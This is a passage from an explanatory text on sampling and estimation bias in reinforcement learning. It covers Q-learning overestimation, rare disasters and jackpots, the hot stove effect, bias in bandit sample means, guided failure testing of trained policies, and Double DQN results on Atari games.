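Double Q-learning can fail on the same kind of problem. If it values both sides at less than zero, the learner stops and misses the side with the positive average. Döring and colleagues therefore combine both methods in an algorithm called ADDQ. It estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action and relies more on double Q-learning where an action's spread is large compared with that of the other actions in the same state. In a grid world with a quiet region and a noisy one, ADDQ reduced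 the bias more than three methods that keep several tables.

### How long the overestimate lasts

Li and colleagues showed that Q-learning has a more basic limitation than a badly chosen learning rate, which might explain the roulette results on its own. They calculated how many samples Q-learning needs to bring every estimate within ε of the truth, assuming a simulator that provides a new sample of every action in every state in each round.

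If each state has only one action, there is nothing to maximize over, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. No method can do better. With two or more actions, Q-learning needs a number proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). This is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. Li and colleagues constructed a problem with four states and two actions where Q-learning is this slow, whether the learning rate is constant or declines on a well-chosen schedule, so a better proof could not remove the extra factor.

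Some other methods avoid this bias. One estimates the probabilities of moving between states and then calculates the best policy from them, which takes more memory and computation. When Li and colleagues wrote, it was unclear whether double Q-learning needs fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning.

Chen and colleagues attribute the additional factor to overestimation. This fits, since the factor is absent when there is only one action. But the result concerns squared error, which is the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given amount, so it doesn't prove by itself that the estimates are too high.

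*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyzes overestimates and underestimates separately. It builds on *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021), which bounds the error from above and below with two simpler processes. The two kinds of error behave differently because Q-learning values the next state by the highest of its estimates for the actions there. It can undervalue the state only if its estimate for the best action is too low, but a high estimate for any action, even a bad one, can make it overvalue the state.

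Lee gives an example with one state and two actions that are both worth zero, with γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.05. The learner tries the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. Its estimate for the first action starts 20 too low, and its estimate for the second starts 1 too high. If we replace the random sampling with its average effect, the negative error disappears after about 70 updates, while the positive one takes almost 1,400 to halve.

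The second action always has the higher estimate, so both targets use that estimate as the maximum. The second action's target has 90% of the error in its current estimate, and the action gets only one update in ten. The first action gets most of the updates, but its target is based on the second action's inflated value, so its estimate also rises above zero and becomes too high.

Lee's general theorem is weaker than this example. It gives upper bounds for positive and negative errors and shows that the bound for positive errors can shrink more slowly. The actual errors may be well below these bounds, so a particular run may not show the difference. Lee also states that the theorem does not prove that Q-learning's estimates are too high on average in every problem.

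## An action that rarely ends in disaster

Q-learning goes wrong in roulette because it keeps taking the highest of many noisy estimates. A learner can also go wrong when comparing a single risky action with a safe payment, if the action usually pays a little and very occasionally loses a lot.

Suppose an action pays +1 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 otherwise. Its value is 0.999 − 2, or about −1. The alternative is a sure payment of 0.5. A learner that tries the action 100 times gets one of these estimates:

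| Disasters in 100 trials | Probability | Estimated value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1 | +2 |
| 1 | 9.1% | −19 | −18 |
| 2 | 0.4% | −39 | −38 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | −59 or less | −58 or worse |

The estimate is unbiased because the few samples that contain a disaster make the action look far worse than it is, which offsets the many samples that make it look better. But nine times out of ten the learner sees no disaster, so it prefers the action to the safe payment and loses 1.5 per choice on average.

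The action's returns have a standard deviation of 63, so the standard error of their average after 100 trials is 6.3. If the errors were normally distributed, the action would look better than the safe payment only 41% of the time. The skewness of the returns raises this to 90.5%.

After 693 trials, the chance that the learner has seen no disasters is still one half, and it falls to 5% only after 2,995. More data doesn't always help. After 4,000 trials, a single disaster is enough to pull the average below 0.5, so the learner makes the wrong choice only if it has seen none, which happens 1.8% of the time. After 4,003 trials, one disaster is no longer enough, so the learner also chooses wrongly if it has seen exactly one, and the chance of a wrong choice rises to 9.1%. By 10,000 trials it is down to 0.3%. These figures are for a learner that makes a fixed number of trials and then decides,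 and the result changes if it keeps sampling the action it prefers.

A cautious learner could calculate how bad the action might be. After n trials without a disaster, statisticians usually treat any disaster rate up to about 3/n as compatible with the data, since a higher rate would have produced at least one disaster 95% of the time. After 100 such trials, the rate could be as high as 3%, which would make the action worth about −59. But this calculation requires the size of the loss, and a learner that has never experienced the disaster has no data on it.

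### Rare jackpots

If the signs are reversed, the action loses 1 with probability 0.999 and gains 2,000 otherwise. Its expected value is about +1, twice the safe payment. In 90.5% of samples, all 100 outcomes are small losses, and this sampling error makes the learner too cautious. It estimates the action's value as −1 and takes the safe payment.

A learner can come to prefer actions with rare, large payoffs when there are many of them, even if each loses on average. Suppose there are ten lotteries that each lose 1 with probability 0.999 and pay 500 otherwise, so that each is worth about −0.5. If the learner tries each lottery 100 times, a single jackpot raises that lottery's estimate to about 4. A given lottery has a 9.5% chance of paying at least one jackpot in those trials, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 63%. A learner that picks the highest estimate will therefore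 usually choose a losing lottery over the safe payment. Single-number bets at the roulette table also have rare, large payoffs, and one early win among the 38 bets was enough to inflate Q-learning's estimates.

If the learner instead compares ten disaster-prone actions, it will almost certainly see no disasters in its samples of at least one. The highest estimate can never exceed 1, however many actions it compares, because 1 is the largest return such an action can give. Rare disasters therefore make an overestimate very likely, but it will be modest compared with the overestimates that rare jackpots can cause.

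### Values calculated from estimated probabilities

Instead of averaging the returns of whole runs, a *model-based* learner counts how often each action leads to each next state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities and calculates values from those. Its estimates can be skewed even if no single outcome is very rare, because it multiplies probabilities along a path.

Imagine an accident that costs 8 and happens only if three safeguards fail one after another. Each fails half the time, so the chance of an accident is 1/8 and the value is −1. The learner has tested each safeguard twice, so it estimates each failure rate as 0, 1/2 or 1. Multiplying the three estimates gives these results:

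| Estimated chance of an accident | Probability | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| 1/8 | 12.5% | −1 |
| 1/4 | 18.8% | −2 |
| 1/2 | 9.4% | −4 |
| 1 | 1.6% | −8 |

The estimates average −1, which is correct, but 58% of the time the learner estimates the danger as zero, because a single safeguard with no recorded failures makes the whole product zero. It would therefore usually reject full protection in exchange for 0.5 of reward. If the path led to a prize of 8 instead, the same calculation would undervalue it 58% of the time.

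Zhang, Tang and Yao (2017) worked out the general pattern in *Log-normality and Skewness of Estimated State/Action Values in Reinforcement Learning*. The value of a state is the sum, over all paths that start there, of each path's probability times its discounted reward. The logarithm of a path's estimated probability is the sum of the logarithms of its steps' estimated probabilities. Sums of many independent terms tend toward a normal distribution, so the path's estimated probability is roughly *log-normal*, meaning that its logarithm is roughly normal. This requires enough data that no step's estimated probability is zero. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values, and most values drawn from it fall below its average.

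The size of the effect depends on the length of the path and the amount of data. If a path has L different steps, each with probability p and each tested n times, then the spread parameter s of the log-normal distribution is given roughly by

s² = L(1 − p)/(np).

For a path of ten steps with p = 1/2, ten tests of each step give s = 1, and the estimated probability of the path is too low about 69% of the time. With 1,000 tests of each step, this falls to 52%.

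The sign of the reward determines which way the estimated value is skewed. If a path's probability is usually underestimated, a gain at the end of it adds too little to the estimate and a loss subtracts too little. In most samples, a policy therefore looks better than it is if its main losses lie at the end of long, poorly tested paths, and worse than it is if its main gains lie there. Where gains and losses are mixed, the two effects partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that the skew can differ greatly between policies for the same problem, so a learner tends to pick lower-value policies that are more likely to be overestimated.

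The paper's experiments illustrated both overestimation and underestimation, but only in simple problems. Its conference reviewers liked the analysis, though one called the experiments "very small and contrived" and wondered whether correcting the skewness would help at a larger scale. Another was disappointed that the paper didn't test its suggested remedies, which included balancing the influence of positive and negative rewards. This reviewer also asked whether the result applies to model-free methods such as Q-learning, which never estimate transition probabilities.

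There is some evidence of skewness in model-free learning, but it concerns the errors within one training run, not how a value estimate varies from one sample to another, so it doesn't settle the reviewer's question. A neural network that estimates values usually learns by minimizing the squared difference between its estimates and their targets, which implicitly assumes normally distributed errors. Earlier work found that these errors are often skewed because of the way the targets are calculated. *Symmetric Q-learning* (Omura, Osa and colleagues, 2024) added random noise with a mean of zero to the targets so that the errors became closer to normal, and a leading algorithm then needed less experience to learn simulated control tasks.

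Estimating probabilities can also introduce bias if the same step occurs more than once. If an accident requires a single safeguard to fail twice in a row, the learner squares one estimate instead of multiplying separate ones. When the safeguard fails half the time, the true chance of an accident is 1/4, but the squared estimate after two tests averages 3/8. On average, this makes penalties look too severe and prizes too large.

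*Model-based reinforcement learning with small sample size* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2017 paper, showed experimentally that this bias can be large when there is little data, and in some cases disastrous for learning. According to Zhang, researchers had considered it insignificant. Zhang proposes a correction that resamples the existing data and so needs no new trials. He also argues that comparing two estimated values directly is a poor way to choose a policy when their distributions are lopsided. A voting method, also based on resampling, made bad choices significantly less likely.

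With enough data, the skewness fades. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) proves that estimated transition probabilities, and the value of the best policy calculated from them, become normally distributed as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learner revisits every combination of state and action without very long gaps. Rare events delay this convergence. After 1,000 trials of the action that loses 2,000 once in a thousand times, 74% of samples contain either no disaster or exactly one. The estimate in those samples is either 1 or about −1, so the distribution of estimates is still far from normal.

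### Finding the failures that ordinary tests miss

Engineers face the same problem when they test a finished policy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker that believes one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Its self-driving car is worth using only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, so the company would have to drive it at least that far to find out. Even that test is not very strict, because a car with exactly this accident rate would get through 100 million miles without an accident 37% of the time.

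Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, tested simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stand without falling over. Training took almost 300,000 episodes, or complete runs. Of five trained humanoids, the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would miss every fall 91% of the time, and even a test of 300,000 would miss them all 6.5% of the time. (Rare failures are just as easy to miss when a language model learns from a small group of answers to each question.)

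The researchers solved this by testing the humanoid mostly in situations where it was likely to fall. They trained a neural network to use the body's starting position to predict the probability of a fall. The finished policy fell too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier versions, which had fallen more often during training. To find a failure, their program generated many starting positions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

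In the median case, finding a failure with the predictor took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The search took six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took five episodes instead of about 1,000. A simpler method, which reran the starting positions that had led to falls during training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five humanoids, since a policy can learn to handle the situations it trained on and still fail in others.

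A test that concentrates on dangerous situations will exaggerate how often the policy fails in normal use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each result a weight. If p(x) is the probability of starting position x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × c,

where the sum is over n test runs and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

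For example, say one starting position in 100 is dangerous and leads to failure 10% of the time, while the others are safe. The overall failure rate is 0.001, the same as for the action at the start of this section, and 100 ordinary tests will miss the problem 90.5% of the time. If half of the tests begin from the dangerous position instead, each failure there gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 100 tests we can expect five failures, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.02/100 = 0.001. The chance of seeing no failures drops to 0.6%.

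The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out. A dangerous position that comes up 50 times as often in the test as in normal use gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the test never excludes a position from which the policy can fail. Uesato and colleagues showed that the most precise estimate comes from choosing positions in proportion to p(x) times the square root of the failure probability. A position with a 1% risk is then tested a tenth as often as an equally common one where failure is certain, rather than a hundredth as often.

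Their method needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. For the driving policy, it needed 750 instead of 11,000.

A bad predictor can bring back the original problem. If the test in the example began from the dangerous position only once in 1,000 runs, 99% of samples of 100 runs would contain no failures, and a single failure would give an estimate 100 times too high. The estimates would still be correct on average, but nearly every sample would make the policy look safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They note that a predictor trained on weaker versions of a policy usually overestimates the danger, which helps, but the approach fails if the finished policy goes wrong in entirely new ways. If ordinary tests are run alongside the guided ones, the two together take at most twice as many runs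 as ordinary testing alone would need.

Another experiment compared ways of choosing the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. After ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 still had no failures, so choosing among them was a matter of chance. Guided testing quickly eliminated the weak policies and picked one that was more than three times as reliable. A learner that ranks its policies by observed returns has the same problem as ordinary testing, because many policies have perfect records and those records don't show which policies are reliable.

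### When the average itself favours ruin

Better estimates help only if maximising the average return is the right goal. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game in which a player starts with 100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's money and tails takes away 40%, so each toss raises the average by 5%. After two tosses the player has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but the player has lost money in three of the four outcomes.

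One head and one tail multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. After 1,000 tosses the average is around 10²³, but only about one player in 7,000 has more than the original 100. Baumann and colleagues call such rewards *non-ergodic*, meaning the average over many players at one moment differs from the average over time for a single player. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) gives a similar example, a plant population that grows by 30% in good years and shrinks by 25% in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally likely, the average population grows by 2.5% a year, but almost every population eventually shrinks to nothing because 1.3 × 0.75 is less than 1.

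Baumann and colleagues let a learner decide what fraction of its money to bet on each toss. To maximize the average it should always bet everything. They trained it for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, and then ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses. They also trained a second policy, whose reward for each toss was the change in the logarithm of its money:

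| Reward used in training | Median final amount | Average final amount |
|---|---|---|
| Change in money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of money | 5,645 | 15,883 |

When the player bets everything, heads adds 0.41 to the logarithm of their money and tails subtracts 0.51, so the logarithmic reward no longer favors betting everything. The best fraction to bet is one quarter, which makes a typical player's money grow by 0.6% per toss. Gamblers and investors know this rule as the *Kelly criterion*. In some runs, though, the learner got stuck on never betting.

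The policy trained on money did worse even on its own objective, the average, because a sample of 100 runs usually misses the few enormous wins that make up most of that average. When Baumann and colleagues ran this policy a million times, its average rose to about 48,000. They attribute its risky bets to very large wins in some of the 100,000 training episodes.

A learner that knew every average exactly would bet even more, so sampling error isn't the main reason for the ruin here. Using the logarithm of the final amount changes the objective, much like the risk-averse criteria that designers deliberately add, and also makes it easier to estimate. This logarithm is a sum of many small changes, so it is close to normally distributed, and an estimate from a small sample is about as likely to be too high as too low.

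In most problems nobody knows in advance which transformation to use, so Baumann and colleagues estimate it from the data by measuring how the variance of the changes in return depends on the return so far. They choose a function that is steep where the changes vary little and flat where they vary a lot, so that the transformed changes have roughly the same variance everywhere. In the coin game the changes grow in proportion to the player's money, so this function is the logarithm. But no transformation can correct for a disaster that is missing from the data, and an action that has paid +1 in all 100 trials still has a perfect record after we take logarithms.

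Animals may treat rare extremes differently from ordinary outcomes. In one experiment, 20 rats chose among four ports that gave sugar pellets or imposed time-outs, when they could earn nothing. Less than 1% of outcomes were extreme, either 80 pellets at once or a four-minute time-out, and each port offered a different combination of these extremes. Over 41 sessions of about 120 choices each, 13 of the rats almost completely avoided the ports with extreme time-outs, but only partly favoured those with jackpots. To do this, they accepted smaller gains and larger losses on ordinary choices.

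Standard Q-learning could not reproduce this asymmetry. A version that gave extreme outcomes their own weights matched the rats' choices much better, though a good fit doesn't prove that rats' brains work this way. The rats also avoided the extreme time-outs more strongly just after experiencing one, but a jackpot had no comparable effect.

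## Learners that abandon an option after bad luck

A learner that tries each option a fixed number of times before deciding gets an unbiased average for each. Most learners instead decide as they go, and try an option more often when its results have been good. If early luck makes an option look better than it is, the learner keeps choosing it, and the new results bring the estimate down. After bad luck, the learner switches to another option, so the low estimate stays. Options with variable returns are underestimated most because they produce the largest early errors, so in this case sampling error usually pushes the learner toward caution.

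Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of the research, gives the example of restaurants. People go back to the ones they liked, so they rarely find out that a bad first meal was just bad luck.

### One more sample or ten

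Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that taking fewer samples of an option after a poor start is enough to cause the bias, even if the learner doesn't give up on the option completely. In his example, an option's returns are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. Finally, it averages all the samples.

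Suppose the first two samples average +1, so their sum is 2. The ten new samples add zero on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 instead, only one new sample follows, and the expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start has four times as much weight in the final average.

A positive start averages 0.56 and a negative one −0.56. The final averages are therefore 0.09 after a good start and −0.38 after a bad one, and halfway between them is −0.14. Denrell's general formula, for a learner that compares its first average with the option's true value, is

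bias = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the returns, k is the number of samples in the first round, and h and l are the numbers of further samples after a high and a low start. With k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, the bias is −0.141σ. It is −0.141 for a standard deviation of 1 and −0.705 for a standard deviation of 5, while an option with a fixed payoff has no bias at all. If two options are equally good, the more variable one will therefore look worse on average.

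About 58.5% of the final averages are negative, regardless of the standard deviation. Denrell's simulations gave 58.7% and 58.3% for the two cases. The bias is largest when the option's true value equals the cutoff between taking many samples and taking few. If the cutoff is two standard errors from the true value, the bias is 86% smaller, because luck then rarely changes what the learner does next.

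Denrell proves that the learner's sample average is too low in expectation for any distribution of returns, as long as a higher first average always leads to more samples. The estimate is also too low if the learner uses a fixed learning rate and starts from a correct estimate. The bias reverses if the learner takes more samples after a bad start, so someone who double-checks disappointing results but accepts good ones will tend to overestimate.

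### Why most Bayesian learners are too pessimistic

Shrinkage toward a prior corrects the optimizer's curse, so we might expect it to help here too. A Bayesian learner keeps its estimate closer to the prior when it has few samples, as it does after a bad start. Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in each sample also has a standard deviation of 1, and the learner samples as before. Its estimate is then 75% of the observed average after three samples and 92% after twelve.

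Denrell proves that the average of such learners' final estimates equals the mean of the prior, so in that sense they are unbiased. A Bayesian learner can't expect more data to move its estimate in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have adjusted the estimate. This holds however the learner decides how many samples to take.

Even so, 53.4% of these learners end up believing that their option is worth less than zero, although they all know that only half of the options are. With a noise standard deviation of 5, the share is 57.7%. Denrell gives this figure for a variance of 5, but a variance of 5 gives 55.9%. Low estimates are more common than high ones, but they stay closer to zero because they are based on fewer samples, so the estimates are still correct on average.

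If each learner now had to choose between its option and a guaranteed reward of zero, most would choose the zero. Each estimate is the best possible given that learner's data, so none of them would be making a mistake, and better statistical methods won't remove this kind of caution.

### When bad luck comes late

Denrell had already linked the effect to risk attitudes in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007). A learner that cares only about the average payoff can come to prefer a sure payment to a risky option with the same average and a symmetric distribution. This can happen even with an optimal learning policy, because after enough bad results, further trials may no longer be worth their expected cost.

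There is an exception. If the returns of the risky option are negatively skewed, the learner can come to prefer the risk. To see why, imagine a learner that tries a risky option in every round until its average falls below zero, and then switches for good to a sure payment of zero. The three risky options below are all worth exactly zero. The table gives the share of learners that still choose the risky option:

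| Payoffs of the risky option | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| +1 nine times in ten, otherwise −9 | 90% | 59% | 29% |
| −1 nine times in ten, otherwise +9 | 10% | 10% | 7% |

When returns are negatively skewed, most learners see only gains at first, because small samples usually miss rare losses. Nine in ten learners abandon the lottery-like option after a single try. The preference for risk doesn't last in this example, however, because the running total of a series of fair bets eventually falls below zero, whatever their skew. Every one of these learners would then switch to the sure payment.

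Denrell's model also implies that people take more risks if they can see the outcomes of options they didn't choose. A diner who avoids a restaurant learns nothing more about its food, but an investor who sells a share can still follow its price, which corrects an opinion that was too low.

### One hundred learners and an arm that pays nothing

In these examples the risky option was worth as much as the safe one, so a learner that preferred the safe one earned no less on average. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, tested a case where the risky option was worth more. The test used a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, whose payoffs it doesn't know. One arm always paid 0, while the other paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5.

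Vivanti started 100 Q-learners with the correct value of each arm and let them continue learning. The learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and tried arms at random less and less often. All 100 ended up choosing the arm that paid nothing.

To simplify, we ignore future rewards, so each arm's estimate moves 5% of the way toward each new payoff. The better arm's estimate then fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.40. It is below zero only 0.6% of the time, but it is certain to fall there eventually if training continues for long enough. The learner then switches to the other arm, whose estimate is exactly zero and never changes. It can return only by trying the better arm at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

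A learner that uses ordinary averages is safer, because its estimates fluctuate less as it collects data. But if it never explores, it still has about a 55% chance of abandoning the better arm at some point, and a 34% chance of doing so after a single try.

Vivanti's result may depend on details of the program. The update rule printed in the paper includes future rewards, with γ at 0.95. Under that rule, the estimate for the arm that gives no reward should shrink each time the learner chooses it, until the better arm has the highest estimate again.

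In a milder version of the test, the worse arm's payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the better arm's had one of 7. One learner switched to the worse arm at episode 40 and did not return until episode 320. Vivanti calls this the "Boring Policy Trap". A learner easily leaves a variable arm by mistake, but a steady arm's estimate rarely falls far enough for the learner to switch back.

Vivanti proposes adding zero-mean random noise to the rewards of the steadier arm, so that its estimate also fluctuates and the learner has a chance to leave it. With this change, most of the learners in the original test chose the better arm. Denrell and March similarly found in 2001 that learners take more risks when their learning is slower, less precise or based on a less reliable memory. However, such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

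### An experiment in which people did not become cautious

In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert (2009) tested for the hot stove effect in people using restless bandits, in which an arm's payoffs depend on a hidden state that changes over time. In two experiments, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, which they describe as contradicting the effect.

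Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, so they did react to bad luck. But they were more likely to choose the risky option right after losing with it than right after a safe choice. A person who tries again after a loss collects some of the data needed to correct an estimate that is too low. The constantly changing state may also matter, because it makes an old loss a poor predictor of the option's current return.

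The 2023 review describes other experiments in which the effect accounts for risk aversion and for mistrust of other people. Biele and colleagues showed that people who learn from their own choices don't always become cautious. Their result doesn't contradict Denrell's theorems, which apply only if good results lead to more sampling.

### Every option too low, the winner too high

Statisticians have studied the same bias in clinical trials and online experiments, where early results often determine which treatment or web page gets more trials. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the sample average for every option is biased downward, or at best unbiased, if the sampling rule meets two conditions, as most common bandit algorithms do. The first is that a higher average for an option never makes the learner less likely to pick it. The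 second is that when the learner doesn't pick an option, that option's results don't influence which of the others it picks.

Each option's estimate can be too low on average even though the optimizer's curse makes the highest estimate too high, as one of their examples shows. Two options each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each once, then gives a third trial to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tied. Each option's final average has an expected value of 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the true mean of 0.5. But the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.6875, which is 0.1875 above the true mean, because whichever option comes out ahead has usually been lucky in that run.

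Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners. They distinguish between three decisions that can depend on the data: which option to sample, when to stop and which option to report. Sampling promising options more often biases their averages downward. Stopping when the results look good biases them upward, as does reporting the option that looks best. For example, if an option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and someone tries it until the first success, the expected value of their observed average is 0.69, although the true mean is 0.5.

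Which option to sample, when to stop, and which option to report can all depend on the data. The lil'UCB algorithm samples promising options more often, stops when one of them has had far more trials than the rest, and reports that one. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported option's average is always biased upward, so a company that adopts the option should expect a somewhat lower return than that average.

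For a single option that the analyst picks in advance, they give the bias as

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N],

where N is the number of times the learner samples the option and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the average tends to be high when N is high. Denrell's example fits this formula. Half of his learners have twelve samples that average 0.094, and the other half have three that average −0.376. Pooling all their samples gives the correct answer of zero, since 12 × 0.094 = 3 × 0.376. But if we average the learners' estimates instead, those with three samples count as much as those with twelve.

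### Continued exploration and corrected averages

A learner can avoid permanent underestimates by never giving up on an option completely. The *ε-greedy* rule usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Nie and colleagues compared it with a greedy learner on two options worth 1 and 0.75, whose returns had a standard deviation of 1. The greedy learner's estimates had a bias of −0.32 after 16 samples and −0.20 after 1,000. With ε fixed at 0.1, the bias was −0.25 after 16 samples and practically disappeared in long runs.

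Exploration reduces reward because, with two options and ε at 0.1, the learner picks the option with the lower estimated return 5% of the time. In Vivanti's original test, this would reduce the average reward by 0.05 per choice, whereas getting stuck on the worse option reduces it by 1.

An analyst can also correct the estimates. Nie and colleagues tried three methods on the ε-greedy learner's 16 samples:

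- *Data splitting*, which uses separate samples for choosing and for evaluating, gives unbiased estimates here too. But they rest on only half of the data, and the mean squared error was 23% higher than for the plain averages.
- *Inverse probability weighting* works like importance sampling: it divides each reward by the probability that the learner would pick that option, so a reward from an option with a 5% chance counts 20 times. The result is also unbiased, but a few large weights can dominate it, and the error was 2.4 times as large.
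- A *conditional likelihood* method asks which true values best explain the rewards, given the choices the learner made. It removed 98% of the bias and roughly halved the error. To use it, the analyst has to know the exact sampling rule and add some noise to the learner's choices.

A learner can favor safe options even when its estimates become accurate. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy learners whose exploration fades slowly enough that they still try every option infinitely often, so all their estimates eventually become correct. Yet if a safe option and a risky one with symmetric returns have the same average return, the probability of choosing the safe one approaches 100%.

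The reason can be seen in the running total of the risky option's rewards when the safe payoff is zero. With ε at 0.1, the learner picks the risky option in 95% of rounds while the total is positive, so the total changes quickly and soon crosses zero. While the total is negative, the learner picks the risky option in only 5% of rounds, so collecting the same number of samples takes 19 times as long. The total is therefore below zero most of the time.

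Haupt and Narayanan restore neutrality by dividing each reward by the square root of p, the probability of picking that option. The weighted total then varies by the same amount per round on either side of zero. Dividing by p itself, as inverse probability weighting does, made the learner prefer risk in their simulations. If we keep ε at 0.1 and treat the total as a continuous random process, we can calculate how often the risky option looks better in the long run:

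| Each reward divided by | Risky option looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 19% of the time |
| √p | 50% |
| p | 81% |

The fully weighted total is unbiased, but it is positive 81% of the time and makes up for this with larger negative values.

Haupt and Narayanan proved that the square-root correction restores neutrality between two equally good options, one of them safe, when exploration fades more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. The correction failed in their simulations when they added a third, worse option or let exploration fade as fast as 1/t. An exploration bonus for rarely tried options also restores neutrality, for any number of equally good options.

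Without a correction, the learner can favour the safe option for a long time even when the risky one is better. In one simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 0 and the risky one gave between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1. The chance of a random choice in round t fell as 1/t. This meant about seven random choices in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 in the first million, so the learner had little opportunity to correct a bad start.

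Haupt and Narayanan's main concern is lending. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If a group's repayment records vary more, perhaps because its members have had worse access to credit, an algorithm of this kind may keep rejecting them even if they are more likely to repay than other applicants. The square-root correction would give extra weight to the few loans the bank still makes to them.

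## Atari games and simulated robots

A table of values works for a three-by-three grid, but an Atari game has too many possible screens to list. DQN instead uses a neural network that takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs an estimated value for each action. The network uses the same 1.5 million or so adjustable numbers for every screen, so learning from one screen also changes the estimates for others. It can therefore estimate values for screens it wasn't trained on, but those estimates can be badly wrong.

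### Overestimates without random rewards

At the roulette table, random payouts caused the overestimates, but a learner that approximates its values can overestimate even when nothing is random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) demonstrated this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, using ten hypothetical actions that all have the same true value in any given state. For each action, they fitted a smooth curve to the exact true values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time.

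The curves had different errors, and the highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve passed through every known point but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimates larger. The errors were also larger where the known points were further apart. A learner of this kind will therefore tend to overestimate most where it has the least data, even if the returns there don't vary.

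They also proved a lower bound on the overestimation. If m actions are equally good, the errors in their estimates sum to zero, and the average squared error is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions, the errors must be +e and −e, so the highest estimate is too high by exactly e. The bound holds whatever the source of the errors, even if they aren't independent.

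### Predicted and actual returns in 49 games

Van Hasselt and his co-authors then measured the bias in Atari games, which were deterministic in this experiment. At regular intervals during training, they ran the learner for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action value it estimated in each state it visited. After training, they ran the best policy it had found and averaged the actual discounted returns from each state. If the estimates were unbiased, the two averages would match at the end of training.

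DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In Pong the error was slight, and DQN still played perfectly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that the plots use a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply.

Their remedy, *Double DQN*, adapts tabular double Q-learning. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps and uses to calculate targets. Double DQN picks the best next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the older copy:

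target = r + γ Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest value in the current network.

The table gives scores as percentages, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester:

| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Wizard of Wor | 67% | 111% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |
| Median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% |

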